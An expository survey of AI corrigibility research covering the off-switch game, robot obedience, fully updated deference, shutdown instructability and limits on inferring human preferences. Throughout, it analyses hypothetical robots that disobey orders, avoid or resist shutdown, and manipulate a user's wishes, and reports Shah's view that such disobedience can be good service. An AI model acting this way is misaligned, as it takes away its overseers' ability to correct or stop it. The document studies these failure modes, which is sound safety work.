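Yudkowsky thinks a solution would need an AI that expects its own reasoning about values to go wrong, even after it has allowed for that expectation, and expects people to reason better about them. The closest parallel he finds is a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. He offers this as a direction for research and has no worked-out design.

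### What a robot gains by disobeying

The off-switch game contains a single decision, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) follows a robot through many. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot then does whatever it thinks best. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ that only the person knows. Her orders follow a Boltzmann distribution, so she is more likely to order better actions. The robot hears every order whether or not it obeys, so it loses no information by disobeying. In the off-switch game, it has to wait to find out what she would say.

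Milli and colleagues measure the robot's "autonomy advantage", the expected extra reward from its own choice over the order $o_n$ that she gave:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n, \pi_R(h)) - R(s_n, o_n)\big]$$

A robot that acts on the mean of its belief about θ, given the history $h$ of states and orders up to step *n*, never does worse than a blindly obedient robot. Its advantage over the obedient robot is zero at every step only if it does exactly what the obedient one would, and the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot's estimate of θ converges on the truth, its advantage approaches the largest possible value, and it ends up following only those orders that were optimal anyway. People who make worse decisions gain more from such a robot in the long run, but the gain takes longer to arrive because their orders are noisier evidence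 about θ.

The simulations used ten actions, ten features and randomly drawn weights. The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the human's orders most probable. Its advantage rose and its obedience fell, as the theorems predict. If the model is right, she gets better outcomes than her own orders would have produced.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong lists of features. When the list lacked some features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and its advantage could turn negative, leaving her worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. When the list contained irrelevant extras, the robot was more obedient than with the correct list and still eventually reached the full advantage. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. The excess disobedience makes sense, because the robot will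 treat an order based on a feature it cannot represent as a mistake.

They also propose a check. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always follow the first order it receives, since some θ will almost always justify a single order. So the robot obeys for a trial period of, say, ten orders, and calculates whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. If it often would not have, its features are probably wrong, and it stays obedient permanently. In the simulation, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and just as well when they were not. But the check can miss a missing feature, because the woman's first ten orders may all concern laundry, and a robot with no feature for grief would then pass.

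A wrong estimate of how reliable the human is matters less. It rescales the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ without changing the actions of a robot that uses that estimate, but it can change what the theoretically optimal robot does.

More learning does not help if the robot's model of the human's preferences is missing a feature. Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot with such a model keeps taking worse actions than it could, with positive probability, indefinitely.

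### Disobedience as good service

Rohin Shah accepts that a converged agent may refuse to be switched off, and he doesn't consider this a defect. For example, if a toddler angrily wishes its parents dead, parents who care about the toddler will not kill themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar point with the child in the self-driving car. On this view, an order is evidence of what a person wants, but sometimes poor evidence, so an agent that serves the person well will sometimes disobey.

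Shah also answers the worry that a fully updated agent is just an optimiser with a fixed goal. People fear fixed goals because they expect to specify them wrongly, but an agent in an assistance game learns its goal. If it has the right set of possible goals and the right human model, it has a strong incentive to learn carefully, because a superintelligent agent would have billions of years to use what it learned. Shah calculates that taking a thousand years to learn one bit about the reward function would be worthwhile if that bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result.

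The arithmetic holds for an agent with no preference for earlier rewards, but the standard assistance game includes a discount factor. If the agent discounts by 1% a year, a thousand-year delay destroys more than 99.99% of the value. For the same one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result, it would wait less than an hour. Even a patient agent might not defer to people, since it could study them for a thousand years and refuse to be switched off the whole time because it needs to be running to learn.

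The toddler example works because the parents do know better. A robot with a wrong prior about the letters, or with no feature for grief, becomes just as confident by the same calculation and also refuses to be switched off. The woman who presses the switch and sees the robot carry on cannot tell whether it is right or mistaken. Shah grants most of this, including that a slightly wrong human model may lead to a slightly wrong learned reward, which might be enough for catastrophe. Shah doubts that such a small error could produce an agent that approves of murder, because there is so much evidence that people object to it, but agrees that the safety margins are narrow without a working off switch.

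### The exchange between CHAI and MIRI

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, has defended assistance games against Yudkowsky directly. Scott Alexander collected their replies to each other in the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In Alexander's own example of the problem, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans try to switch it off and point out that it still isn't sure what the colour is. The AI asks them, learns that it is red, then kills them all and makes red paperclips.

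Russell replied that this AI can only be certain of something terrible if somebody gave it a prior that assigns zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. A sensible prior is broad and narrows gradually, and until it has narrowed, the agent acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops asking once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its doubts, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict that this will happen.

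Russell's most interesting argument applies the off-switch theorem to Yudkowsky's extra option, which is to do nothing and keep observing. The agent can announce this action too and let the human decide. Unless it is already certain what she will say, it does best to ask her. If continued observation is sure to be harmless, Russell saw no reason to worry about the agent going ahead with it.

The Arbital argument compares learning first with being shut down at once, but omits the option of proposing to learn first and letting people decide. If the people are flawless judges of the right utility function, that option is at least as good as any other. But such people would never reach for the switch, because in the numbers above, shutting the AI down gives them 60 and letting it learn gives them nearly 100. Since they are reaching for it, the AI should infer that either they are making a mistake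 or the truth lies outside everything it considers possible. An AI that rules out the second explanation will conclude that they are making a mistake. So Russell's argument protects the switch only while the agent expects people's errors to do less harm than its own remaining uncertainty, and by the table above that stops being true quite early.

Russell also argued that a small error in the prior would do little harm. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, in the sense that maximising it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are still far better off than without the machine. This follows from how Russell measures the difference. But it is hard to know whether a learned function is close in this sense, because it can agree with the true one about nearly everything that has happened so far and still lead to something dreadful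 when a powerful agent maximises it. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person, because the goods left out of the description compete for resources with those included.

The sides were closer on two other points. Alexander had written that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level, since somebody has to write the rules for learning them. Russell compared this to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is progress over guessing each root. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that an agent with an incorrect rule will defend it just as firmly. Russell also objected to the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance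 game, saying this is true only of systems based on deep learning. Yudkowsky conceded that programmers can train systems to pursue clearly defined goals in artificial environments, but said they cannot make a program like MuZero pursue actual paperclips rather than a pattern in a webcam image. Programmers would have the same difficulty with a brain-like agent.

Alexander did not side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thought everything Russell wrote made sense unless the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, in which case everything Yudkowsky wrote did. The results on missing features favour Yudkowsky, since they show that a robot can keep learning forever and still be wrong.

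### Respect for orders as a preference

Thorstad argues that an order can matter in itself, whereas so far it has mattered only as a clue to something else. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it than not, but once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent that cares about human preferences may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to shut down, and then prefer to comply. This is an objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after any interference with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. An agent that respects people would probably care about the interference once somebody has made a request.

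This idea works better than the others once the robot's estimates converge. If the woman minds being overruled, that fact is part of θ, and the robot becomes surer of it as it learns about her. Let *r* be how much she minds being bypassed or overruled. For the robot with standard deviation 0.25 and an error rate of 1%, bypassing her is now worth 1 − *r* and waiting is worth 0.99, so it will ask first if *r* is more than about 0.01. But if she says no and the robot can ignore her, it still thinks the action is worth about 0.997. It will then obey only if *r* is nearly 1, which means she minds being overruled about as much as the robot thinks she would enjoy the result.

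That seems plausible for a box of letters, but much less so when the stakes are large, since the robot may believe it is about to do an enormous amount of good. The proposal by Benavoli and colleagues is attractive in such cases because a shutdown instruction would outrank any amount of benefit from the task. They make the human's preference depend on what she says, so that she prefers shutdown if she says "shut down" and prefers the robot to stay on if she says "stay on". They note that this preference, though simple, is hard to learn from data about people's choices, so the designers would have to build it in.

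Thorstad also thinks that a request changes an agent's beliefs. People rarely ask for a shutdown without a reason, so an emphatic request should raise the agent's estimate of the probability of rare and terrible outcomes, provided it gave them some probability to begin with. Thorstad's opponents would have to explain why an agent would be so confused about human wishes, or so indifferent to them, that it ignored an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem does not show that an agent would do this. But Milli and colleagues' robot could do it without being indifferent. If its features don't include the human's wish to have the last word, it will treat her protest as noise.

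### Ways to keep the uncertainty alive

If deference depends on doubt, designers could try to preserve some doubt. One lasting source of it is that people change. The standard game treats θ as constant, but suppose the robot expects U to drift randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.45 a year. A robot that knew her wishes exactly and then heard nothing for five years would be back at a standard deviation of 1 and would have reason to ask again. But a robot that sees her every day faces only one day's drift, a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it has no practical reason to ask. And if the designers score it by whatever she wants at the time, it gains by nudging her towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

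The robot's doubt can also last because she knows facts that it does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which knew her utility function exactly could still choose a disastrous action because it lacked a key fact. For example, she may know that the deeds to the house are in the same box. The robot then has reason to defer even without any uncertainty about θ, but only while she is better informed about something relevant. If it can look inside the box itself, it has less need to ask her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the sources of information available to the agent as a separate condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty.

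A more direct method is for the robot to reserve some probability that its model is wrong and the action would be a catastrophe. If the belief with standard deviation 0.25 also includes a one in ten thousand chance that throwing out the box is worth −1000, acting alone is worth 0.9. The robot will then wait for anyone who errs less than about 9% of the time, which is a higher error rate than it accepted at the start. If she says no and her error rate is 1%, the expected worth of the action drops to about −9 and the robot obeys.

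So a tiny reserve can restore deference, but it has drawbacks. If the reserve is one in five hundred, the robot will never do anything of this kind unless she is there to approve it. The designers have to decide how bad the worst case is. The robot must also believe that she would recognise the catastrophe, because otherwise it learns nothing from her refusal. An ordinary Bayesian robot will also shrink the reserve each time it clears out a cupboard and nothing terrible follows.

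*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes use of that shrinking. Its agent is an idealised learner with a very broad prior over possible environments. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it does familiar things. It can't rule out −*L* if it does something unprecedented, and it has little left to gain, so it prefers not to risk it. If the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, the program hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person. The program also hands over control at random moments, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does. The probability of this falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

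Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that no event with a simple enough description happens for the first time while the agent is following its own plan, so a mentor has to do it first. The early-loss term in the performance bound grows roughly with the cube of *L*, so a more cautious agent has a weaker performance guarantee. The learner is also idealised, and no computer could run it exactly. It maximises an observed reward and does not try to learn what a person wants. Its caution covers only what is new, so it would not apply to throwing out one more old box after a hundred others.

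The designers could let the robot represent options that she cannot compare, instead of keeping it in doubt. It would then not count her wavering over the letters as a series of mistakes. Language models are usually trained without allowing for incomparable options. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them decline. A robot that did allow for such options could be certain about everything in her mind and still find that neither keeping the box nor discarding it was better. However, this removes the robot's reason to overrule her when she really is torn, but not otherwise. It also gives the robot no reason to ask her, unless it cares who makes the choice.

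The agent itself can also have incomplete preferences. Thorstad describes a project by Thornley, Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent tries to do as well as it can in whatever time it has, but does not prefer running for longer, so it has no incentive to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delays the shutdown. The agents learned to do nearly as well as possible for each length of game and to choose among the lengths almost at random.

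This indifference does not depend on the agent's uncertainty, so it remains after the agent's estimates converge. Thorstad objects that the resulting loss has no upper limit. If a longer game would bring in a hundred coins and a shorter one two, the agent still picks the shorter one about half of the time. The indifference also gives the woman less than she might want, because a robot built like this would let her switch it off but, until she did, would see nothing wrong with throwing out the letters.

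### What a converged agent may lack

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, have terms for what is missing. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- it is obedient: it shuts down whenever the person tells it to;
- it ensures that she is vigilant: she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her;
- it is cautious: shutting it down never leaves her worse off on average than a neutral baseline.

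Without the condition about caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions benefits the person on average.

An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever it should, regardless of what anyone tells it. Carey and Everitt show that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned if it knows the person's values and what she has observed, can control its own shutdown, and deals with a person who never requests an unnecessary shutdown. This is the best case for an agent whose estimates have converged. They also prove that, under some conditions, a shutdown-aligned agent has to follow a vigilant person's instructions. One of those conditions is that the agent remains uncertain about her values, so the result doesn't cover an agent that has become certain of them.

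Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what she says. It switches itself off exactly when she would really want it to, so it is shutdown aligned, but she has no control over it. If she changes and now simply wants it to do as she says, the chatbot carries on as before, and she would be better off if it had been shut down from the start. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent leaves a person in control through every such change of mind that does not make her less vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. The woman might decide tonight that she wants to read the letters after all. A robot that relied on a fixed estimate from last year and usually treated her objections as slips would get in her way.

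Instructability requires the person to supervise the agent constantly, and the definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to her true utility function. As Carey and Everitt admit, designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. They suggest substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of her, tools for detecting lies, and penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects, but expect some of these to fall short of what their theorems require.

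Obedience is the exception, because it does not depend on knowing the human's values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses this to modify any goal so that the agent will accept being shut down. According to the paper on the off-switch robot, that robot must already be trying to maximise a person's utility, and how to build such a robot is an open problem. An obedient agent must still understand what counts as shutting down. Pulling the plug is enough for a household robot, but a sudden stop could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity grid, and it would achieve nothing for one that has passed its work on to other agents.

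## Limits on learning what a person wants and how they behave at once

If a brain-like robot's designers didn't give it a model of the human, it would have to learn one. Its only evidence about the person would be their behaviour, which it would need the model to interpret.

A person's behaviour depends on her wants, beliefs and habits. She may leave a box of letters alone because she treasures them, because she thinks the box is empty, or because she rarely looks at that shelf. Her behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine either her wishes or her beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's whole world model, which behaviour also reveals only in part.

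Suppose the robot has several candidate human models and keeps a joint belief over the reward parameter θ and the model *m*:

$$b'(\theta, m) \;\propto\; b(\theta, m)\; m(a^H \mid s;\theta)$$

If two combinations of θ (what the person wants) and *m* (how she behaves) give the same probability to everything she does, observing her never changes their relative probability. Theorists then call θ non-identifiable. When the designers fix *m*, most of these ties disappear, because only θ can vary to account for what she does.

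### Ten quiet days

Suppose the robot's model of the human gives her an 80% chance of leaving the letters alone on any day if she treasures them, and a 40% chance if she doesn't. The robot starts with even odds. Each day she leaves them alone doubles the odds that she treasures them, so ten such days give odds of 1,024 to 1. But if she leaves them alone out of habit, she is equally likely to do so either way, and the odds should still be even. Under a third model, people reread what they treasure, so she is half as likely to leave the letters alone on any day if she treasures them. The same ten days then give odds of 1,024 to 1 that she doesn't.

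Now she asks the robot to get rid of the box. If the robot uses the first model and thinks she misspeaks 1% of the time, her request cuts the odds that she treasures the letters by a factor of 99, to about 10 to 1. So the robot still believes she treasures them and keeps the box against her instructions.

Watching for longer makes this worse. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false usually converges on whichever one predicts least badly. Suppose that on 35% of days she moves the box to reach the iron behind it, whatever she feels about the letters. Then 65% of days are quiet, while the robot expects 80% if she treasures the letters and 40% if she doesn't. Both figures are wrong, but 80% predicts slightly better on average, and after a hundred days the robot's odds are typically about 700 to 1 that she treasures them. If she needs the iron on 45% of days, the robot becomes sure that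 she doesn't treasure them. The tipping point is about 39%, so the robot's conclusion about her feelings depends on how often she irons.

The designers could add habit to the robot's list of models. Suppose the robot starts with equal weight on all four combinations of whether she treasures the letters or not and whether she acts on her feelings or from habit. After ten quiet days, the odds are 2 to 1 that she treasures them, and they would be the same after ten thousand. The robot is now right to be unsure, but it has learned very little.

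### Any wish fits any behaviour

Better data may not be enough for the robot to learn what a person wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which the robot has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thinks that even this problem is wide open.

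His reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the robot imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, the robot needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and predicting her accurately doesn't reveal that. A simple model of error is good enough for a narrow task, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is optimised for doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

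Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also give the robot perfect knowledge of how a person behaves. The robot looks for a reward function and a human model, which they call a planner, that together produce this behaviour. They prove that every reward function belongs to some pair that fits. Their one-line proof pairs the reward function with a human model that ignores it and always outputs what the person does. They also use an existing theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

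Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

- She wants nothing, and her human model just lists what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and always chooses what she wants most.
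- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always chooses what she wants least.

From any pair that fits her behaviour, a program can work out what she does and then build each of these three pairs with a few extra lines. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the shortest pair that fits. A few extra lines can also reverse both the reward function and the human model in the right pair. If she in fact values the letters and acts fairly sensibly, the reversed pair describes a woman who hates the letters and acts perversely, and it predicts exactly the same behaviour.

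The reversed pair is about as simple as the right one, but even a small difference could matter. If the reversal added ten bits to the program, a strict simplicity prior would give the perverse woman about a thousandth of the weight. That would make the reversed pair unlikely, but the three absurd pairs could still be simpler than the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, because a reasonable account of human error must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way of inferring wishes from behaviour.

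These arguments show that the right pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest description of her behaviour, which must also be very long. That shortest description might itself consist of her wishes and how she pursues them. I would not expect this of a brain that evolution assembled from many interacting parts, but nobody has ruled it out.

A brain-like robot has a more immediate problem. Its world model learns by prediction, and all of these pairs predict equally well, so that training doesn't favour the right one. The robot may not separate her wishes from her errors at all. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes describing people to predict them from describing them to find out what they want. An assistant needs the second kind of description.

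People can judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, called normative assumptions. If designers could find a small set of these, the robot might infer the rest from data. The process behind a decision is another source of information. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his manner that his hand is better. She makes the same move either way, but in the first case she considers the cards and in the second she studies Bob. An observer who could see inside her head could tell the two cases apart if it knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

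They also show that the ambiguity can reward manipulation. Suppose the robot could talk a person into new wishes. It is 99% sure that this would merely override her real wishes, and gives a 1% chance that the new wishes would be the ones that count. Leaving her mind unchanged and serving her present wishes is worth 60. The new wishes could be easier to satisfy. Changing her mind would then be worth 100 if the new wishes count and 59.8 if the old ones do. Its expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8, or about 60.2, so the robot does it.

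### How wrong a human model can be

Designers might supply a rough human model and hope that a small error in it causes only a small error in what the robot learns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out when this holds. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank all policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite.

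As with Milli and colleagues' robot, a wrong value of β does little harm because the ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the Boltzmann model tolerates departures from it only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann person with a slightly different reward function would. Few human errors are likely to meet this condition.

Skalse and Abate then prove three negative results. The first concerns small errors in the behaviour itself. For any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, there are reward functions with nearly opposite rankings that produce nearly identical behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, for example, β and her rewards appear only as a product, so a woman who cares intensely but chooses very erratically looks like one who hardly cares. A very erratic woman who loves the letters might keep them 50.1% of the time, and an equally erratic woman who hates them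 might keep them 49.9% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points could then lead the agent to mistake one for the other.

The second concerns the discount rate. Suppose she discounts the future by 5% a day and the robot's model assumes 4%. Imagine a reward of 960 on the day the box leaves the house for good, followed by a penalty of 40 on every later day. At 4%, the penalties are worth 960 on the day the box leaves, so they cancel the reward and the combination would not affect behaviour. The robot can therefore add both to its estimate of her wishes and fit the data equally well. At her real rate, the penalties come to only 760, so the robot has attributed to her a wish, worth 200, to be rid of the letters. Multiplying the reward and penalties by a thousand would fit her behaviour just as well and make that wish worth 200,000.

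The third result is the same for small errors about the probabilities of each action's consequences. In both cases, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, however small the error is.

These are worst cases. Nobody has a wish like the one in the discounting example, and a sensible prior would give it very little weight. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the true one stays in the set. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong human models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. But Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of error, and their theorems rule out any general guarantee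 that a nearly right model gives a nearly right answer.

### Testing her instead of watching

A person may also be mistaken about her own experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Each option has a fixed but unknown chance of turning out well, and a biased user misperceives some of the results. Suppose one option is a bundle of letters, 40% of them pleasant to read, and she remembers half of the unpleasant ones as pleasant. She will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if 70% of the letters were pleasant. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess which of the two users she is, however long it watches.

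Confirmation bias, where she discounts bad results more heavily the surer she is, can leave her stuck with an inferior option forever. An observer can detect this bias by making her favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user eventually gives up, while a biased one explains the failures away and carries on, and a finite number of failures is enough to tell them apart as reliably as the observer likes. This means the robot has to spoil her evenings with the letters to find out what they mean to her. The test also requires her to be fairly confident beforehand and the observer to know what each type of user would do, and it can fail for the simpler, fixed kind of misperception.

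*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the person is still discovering what she likes. If the robot knows only that her choices improve until her average loss approaches zero, it can learn which action is best for her, and copying her last choice is nearly enough. But no method can reliably learn how much better that action is than the others. If the robot knows instead that her choices are settling into a Boltzmann pattern with a given β, it can also learn how much each action is worth to her, apart from an overall constant. The robot needs these amounts in the off-switch game, where its decision whether to wait for her depends on how much she stands to gain and lose.

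### Carey's mistaken robot

In the off-switch proofs, the robot was unsure of θ but knew how rewards depend on θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the second assumption. Let θ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can choose a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That robot is still unsure about θ, but the risky action looks better to it either way, so it ignores whatever the human recommends. If θ is 1, she loses 50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers her average result by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in any other game, so her average is negative.

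Adding a shutdown button after the first step changes nothing, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, it does. Carey tries two repairs:

- The programmers pay the robot well for shutting down. The sound robots then shut down too, and nobody gets any work out of them.
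- They pay it exactly what it would have expected if it had carried on. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, and fails if it gains a little, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

Carey also finds a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model can explain the orders. Suppose the robot's world model has a single concept for "clear the box out of the cupboard" that covers both the attic and the dustbin. Whenever the woman sends something to the attic, the robot predicts her correctly and passes its test. After the trial period, it puts everything in the dustbin. A brain-like robot forms its own categories of action, so it could easily make this mistake.

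Carey built these examples to fail. They show that uncertainty about θ doesn't protect against errors elsewhere, but not how common such errors would be. A shutdown button is meant for those cases, so Carey wants it to depend on a small module whose code programmers can verify, and wants the rest of the system to have a slight incentive to keep that module.

### Actions as signals

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a robot with the wrong human model finished the wrong shape, which shows that a person can lose control even when the robot's set of possible goals includes hers. After two blocks, the person and the robot each have one more to place. Her shape needs both on the side, while the other needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot interprets her literally and its prior for her shape is below 1/3, it still considers the other shape more likely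 after she places her block on the side, so it completes that shape by putting its own block on top.

A top move doesn't help her either. The robot rules out the shape she wants, puts its own block on the side, and completes the other shape again. She has no third move in the task. Whenever a move is also a best move for some other goal, a literal robot can't become certain of her goal from that move alone.

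The other robot in the paper expects her to choose moves partly for their effect on a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Let *x* be the chance that the literal robot also plays on the side after she does, and *y* the chance that it also plays on top after she does. If she wants her own shape, a side move is worth 2*x* to her and a top move −2*y*, so she plays on the side. If she wants the other shape, a side move is worth 2(1 − *x*) and a top move 2(1 − *y*). After a top move, the literal robot is certain that she wants the other shape, but after a side move it has some doubt. It is therefore more likely to make the wrong move after a side move, so *x* is larger than *y* and she does better by playing on top. Because the two goals call for different moves, a robot that reasons this way becomes certain which shape she wants when she plays on the side, provided she is perfectly rational.

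The result holds under fairly strict conditions. With a prior of 0.2 and a moderately noisy imagined robot, a side move raises the belief in her shape to about 71% if her reliability β is 5, but only to 31% if it is 1, which is too low to change what the robot does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning is optimal for games in which she loses nothing by signalling, which is true here because either order of blocks gives the same result. They also leave out moves that don't belong to the task, such as putting a block somewhere else or knocking the tower over, though a real woman could make them.

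The robot can also read too much into her moves. Suppose she builds as if she were alone, and she wants her own shape 20% of the time. The literal robot then builds the wrong thing in 20% of games. The robot that looks for signals does so in 40%, because half the people who want the other shape start on the side without meaning it as a signal. However, once she knows how that robot interprets her moves, she can get what she wants from it next time, which she can't do with the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend their robot on the grounds that it gives her more control over the result even if its model of her is inaccurate.

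### Doubt that her choices cannot settle

A robot that can't identify a person's wishes will not necessarily remain unsure of them and keep deferring to her. That depends on whether its remaining hypotheses disagree about what she will do.

Suppose throwing the box out is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot knows that she says what she means, acting alone is worth 2 and asking is worth 6, because she will stop it in the bad cases. Now suppose its two hypotheses are a matching pair like the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Either she wants the box gone and says what she means, or she wants to keep it and says the opposite. The robot is as unsure of her wishes as before, but both hypotheses predict that she will say yes. Asking is therefore worth 2, the same as acting alone, and if asking has even a slight downside, acting alone is better. If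 she unexpectedly says no, that is equally strong evidence against both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing about whether she wants the box.

All the pairs that fit her behaviour perfectly are like this, because her behaviour includes what she does with the off switch. Fully updated deference is a problem for robots that have finished learning. A robot that is unsure only about which of these pairs is correct has the same problem, even though it hasn't learned what she wants.

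### Whether wishes separate from the rest of thinking

The assistance game and Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs both assume that a person has wishes and that something else turns those wishes into actions. John Wentworth, who studies which concepts any capable learner would form, disagreed with Byrnes about this in an online exchange. They were discussing how an AI should treat something its makers had never considered, such as an "em", a human mind running on a computer.

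Byrnes said that he would decide whether he cared about ems by thinking about them, drawing analogies, perhaps reading some philosophy, and noticing which thoughts moved him. An AI with human-like innate drives could do the same. Wentworth replied that the AI needn't have such drives and only has to model human reasoning well enough to work out how much people would value ems. Byrnes objected that deciding whether to care about ems uses the same mental activities as making sense of any confusing topic or proving a theorem, so a module that predicted the answer would be a complete human-like mind. If that mind were good and wise, the AI around it would be redundant, and if it weren't, the AI might not be able to tell.

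Wentworth tentatively expected that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest of human reasoning, and that an AI could use it without copying how people think about everything else. He gave the example of someone who wants a cheap fusion generator and doesn't think to ask whether the design could be turned into a bomb. That person knows their own values well enough but fails to ask the right question about the world. A more powerful AI should notice more such problems, so it has to apply human values without inheriting human oversights. Byrnes thought that no AI would ever be free of these oversights, but that training and outside review could reduce them, and that an AI with human-like social instincts could still be unusually careful.

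Neither of them had evidence that would settle the matter. If Wentworth is right, the problem of matching pairs would be much easier, because the brain would have a real boundary between wishes and errors, and a learner with the right concepts might find it. The variety of human judgements that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is some evidence against a clean boundary, but it doesn't rule one out.

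The woman may not yet know what she wants done with the letters. If the robot asks, she might read one, remember something she had forgotten, and only then decide. If Byrnes is right, the robot would need to model nearly all of her thinking to predict her decision. If Wentworth is right, the robot could find the part of her that cares about the letters and give that part the information about the damp.

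## Why a reward module cannot simply name a concept the agent has learned

Even if a brain-like robot's world model comes to contain a distinct entry for what the woman wants, the programmers still have to connect the robot's motivation to it. They would like the reward module to include a line such as "if she wants this, give reward". The argument that nobody can write that line goes like this:

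1. Code in the reward module can respond only to signals whose location and meaning the programmers know when they write it.
2. The world model learns its entries without labels, and a second robot raised in the same house would store the same knowledge in different places.
3. So the programmers can't write code in advance that reads the entry for her preferences.
4. No signal that they do know in advance always matches her preferences.
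5. So any reward for doing what she wants has to go through a stand-in.

A reward module can easily detect sugar on the tongue, because the programmers chose which wire carries the sensor's signal and can compare its reading with a threshold in a few lines of code. That code keeps working whatever the robot later comes to believe about sugar. Byrnes imagines the learned world model, by contrast, as ten million unlabelled nodes joined by a billion links. In one link, node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. This link happens to mean that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody could learn that from the data alone.

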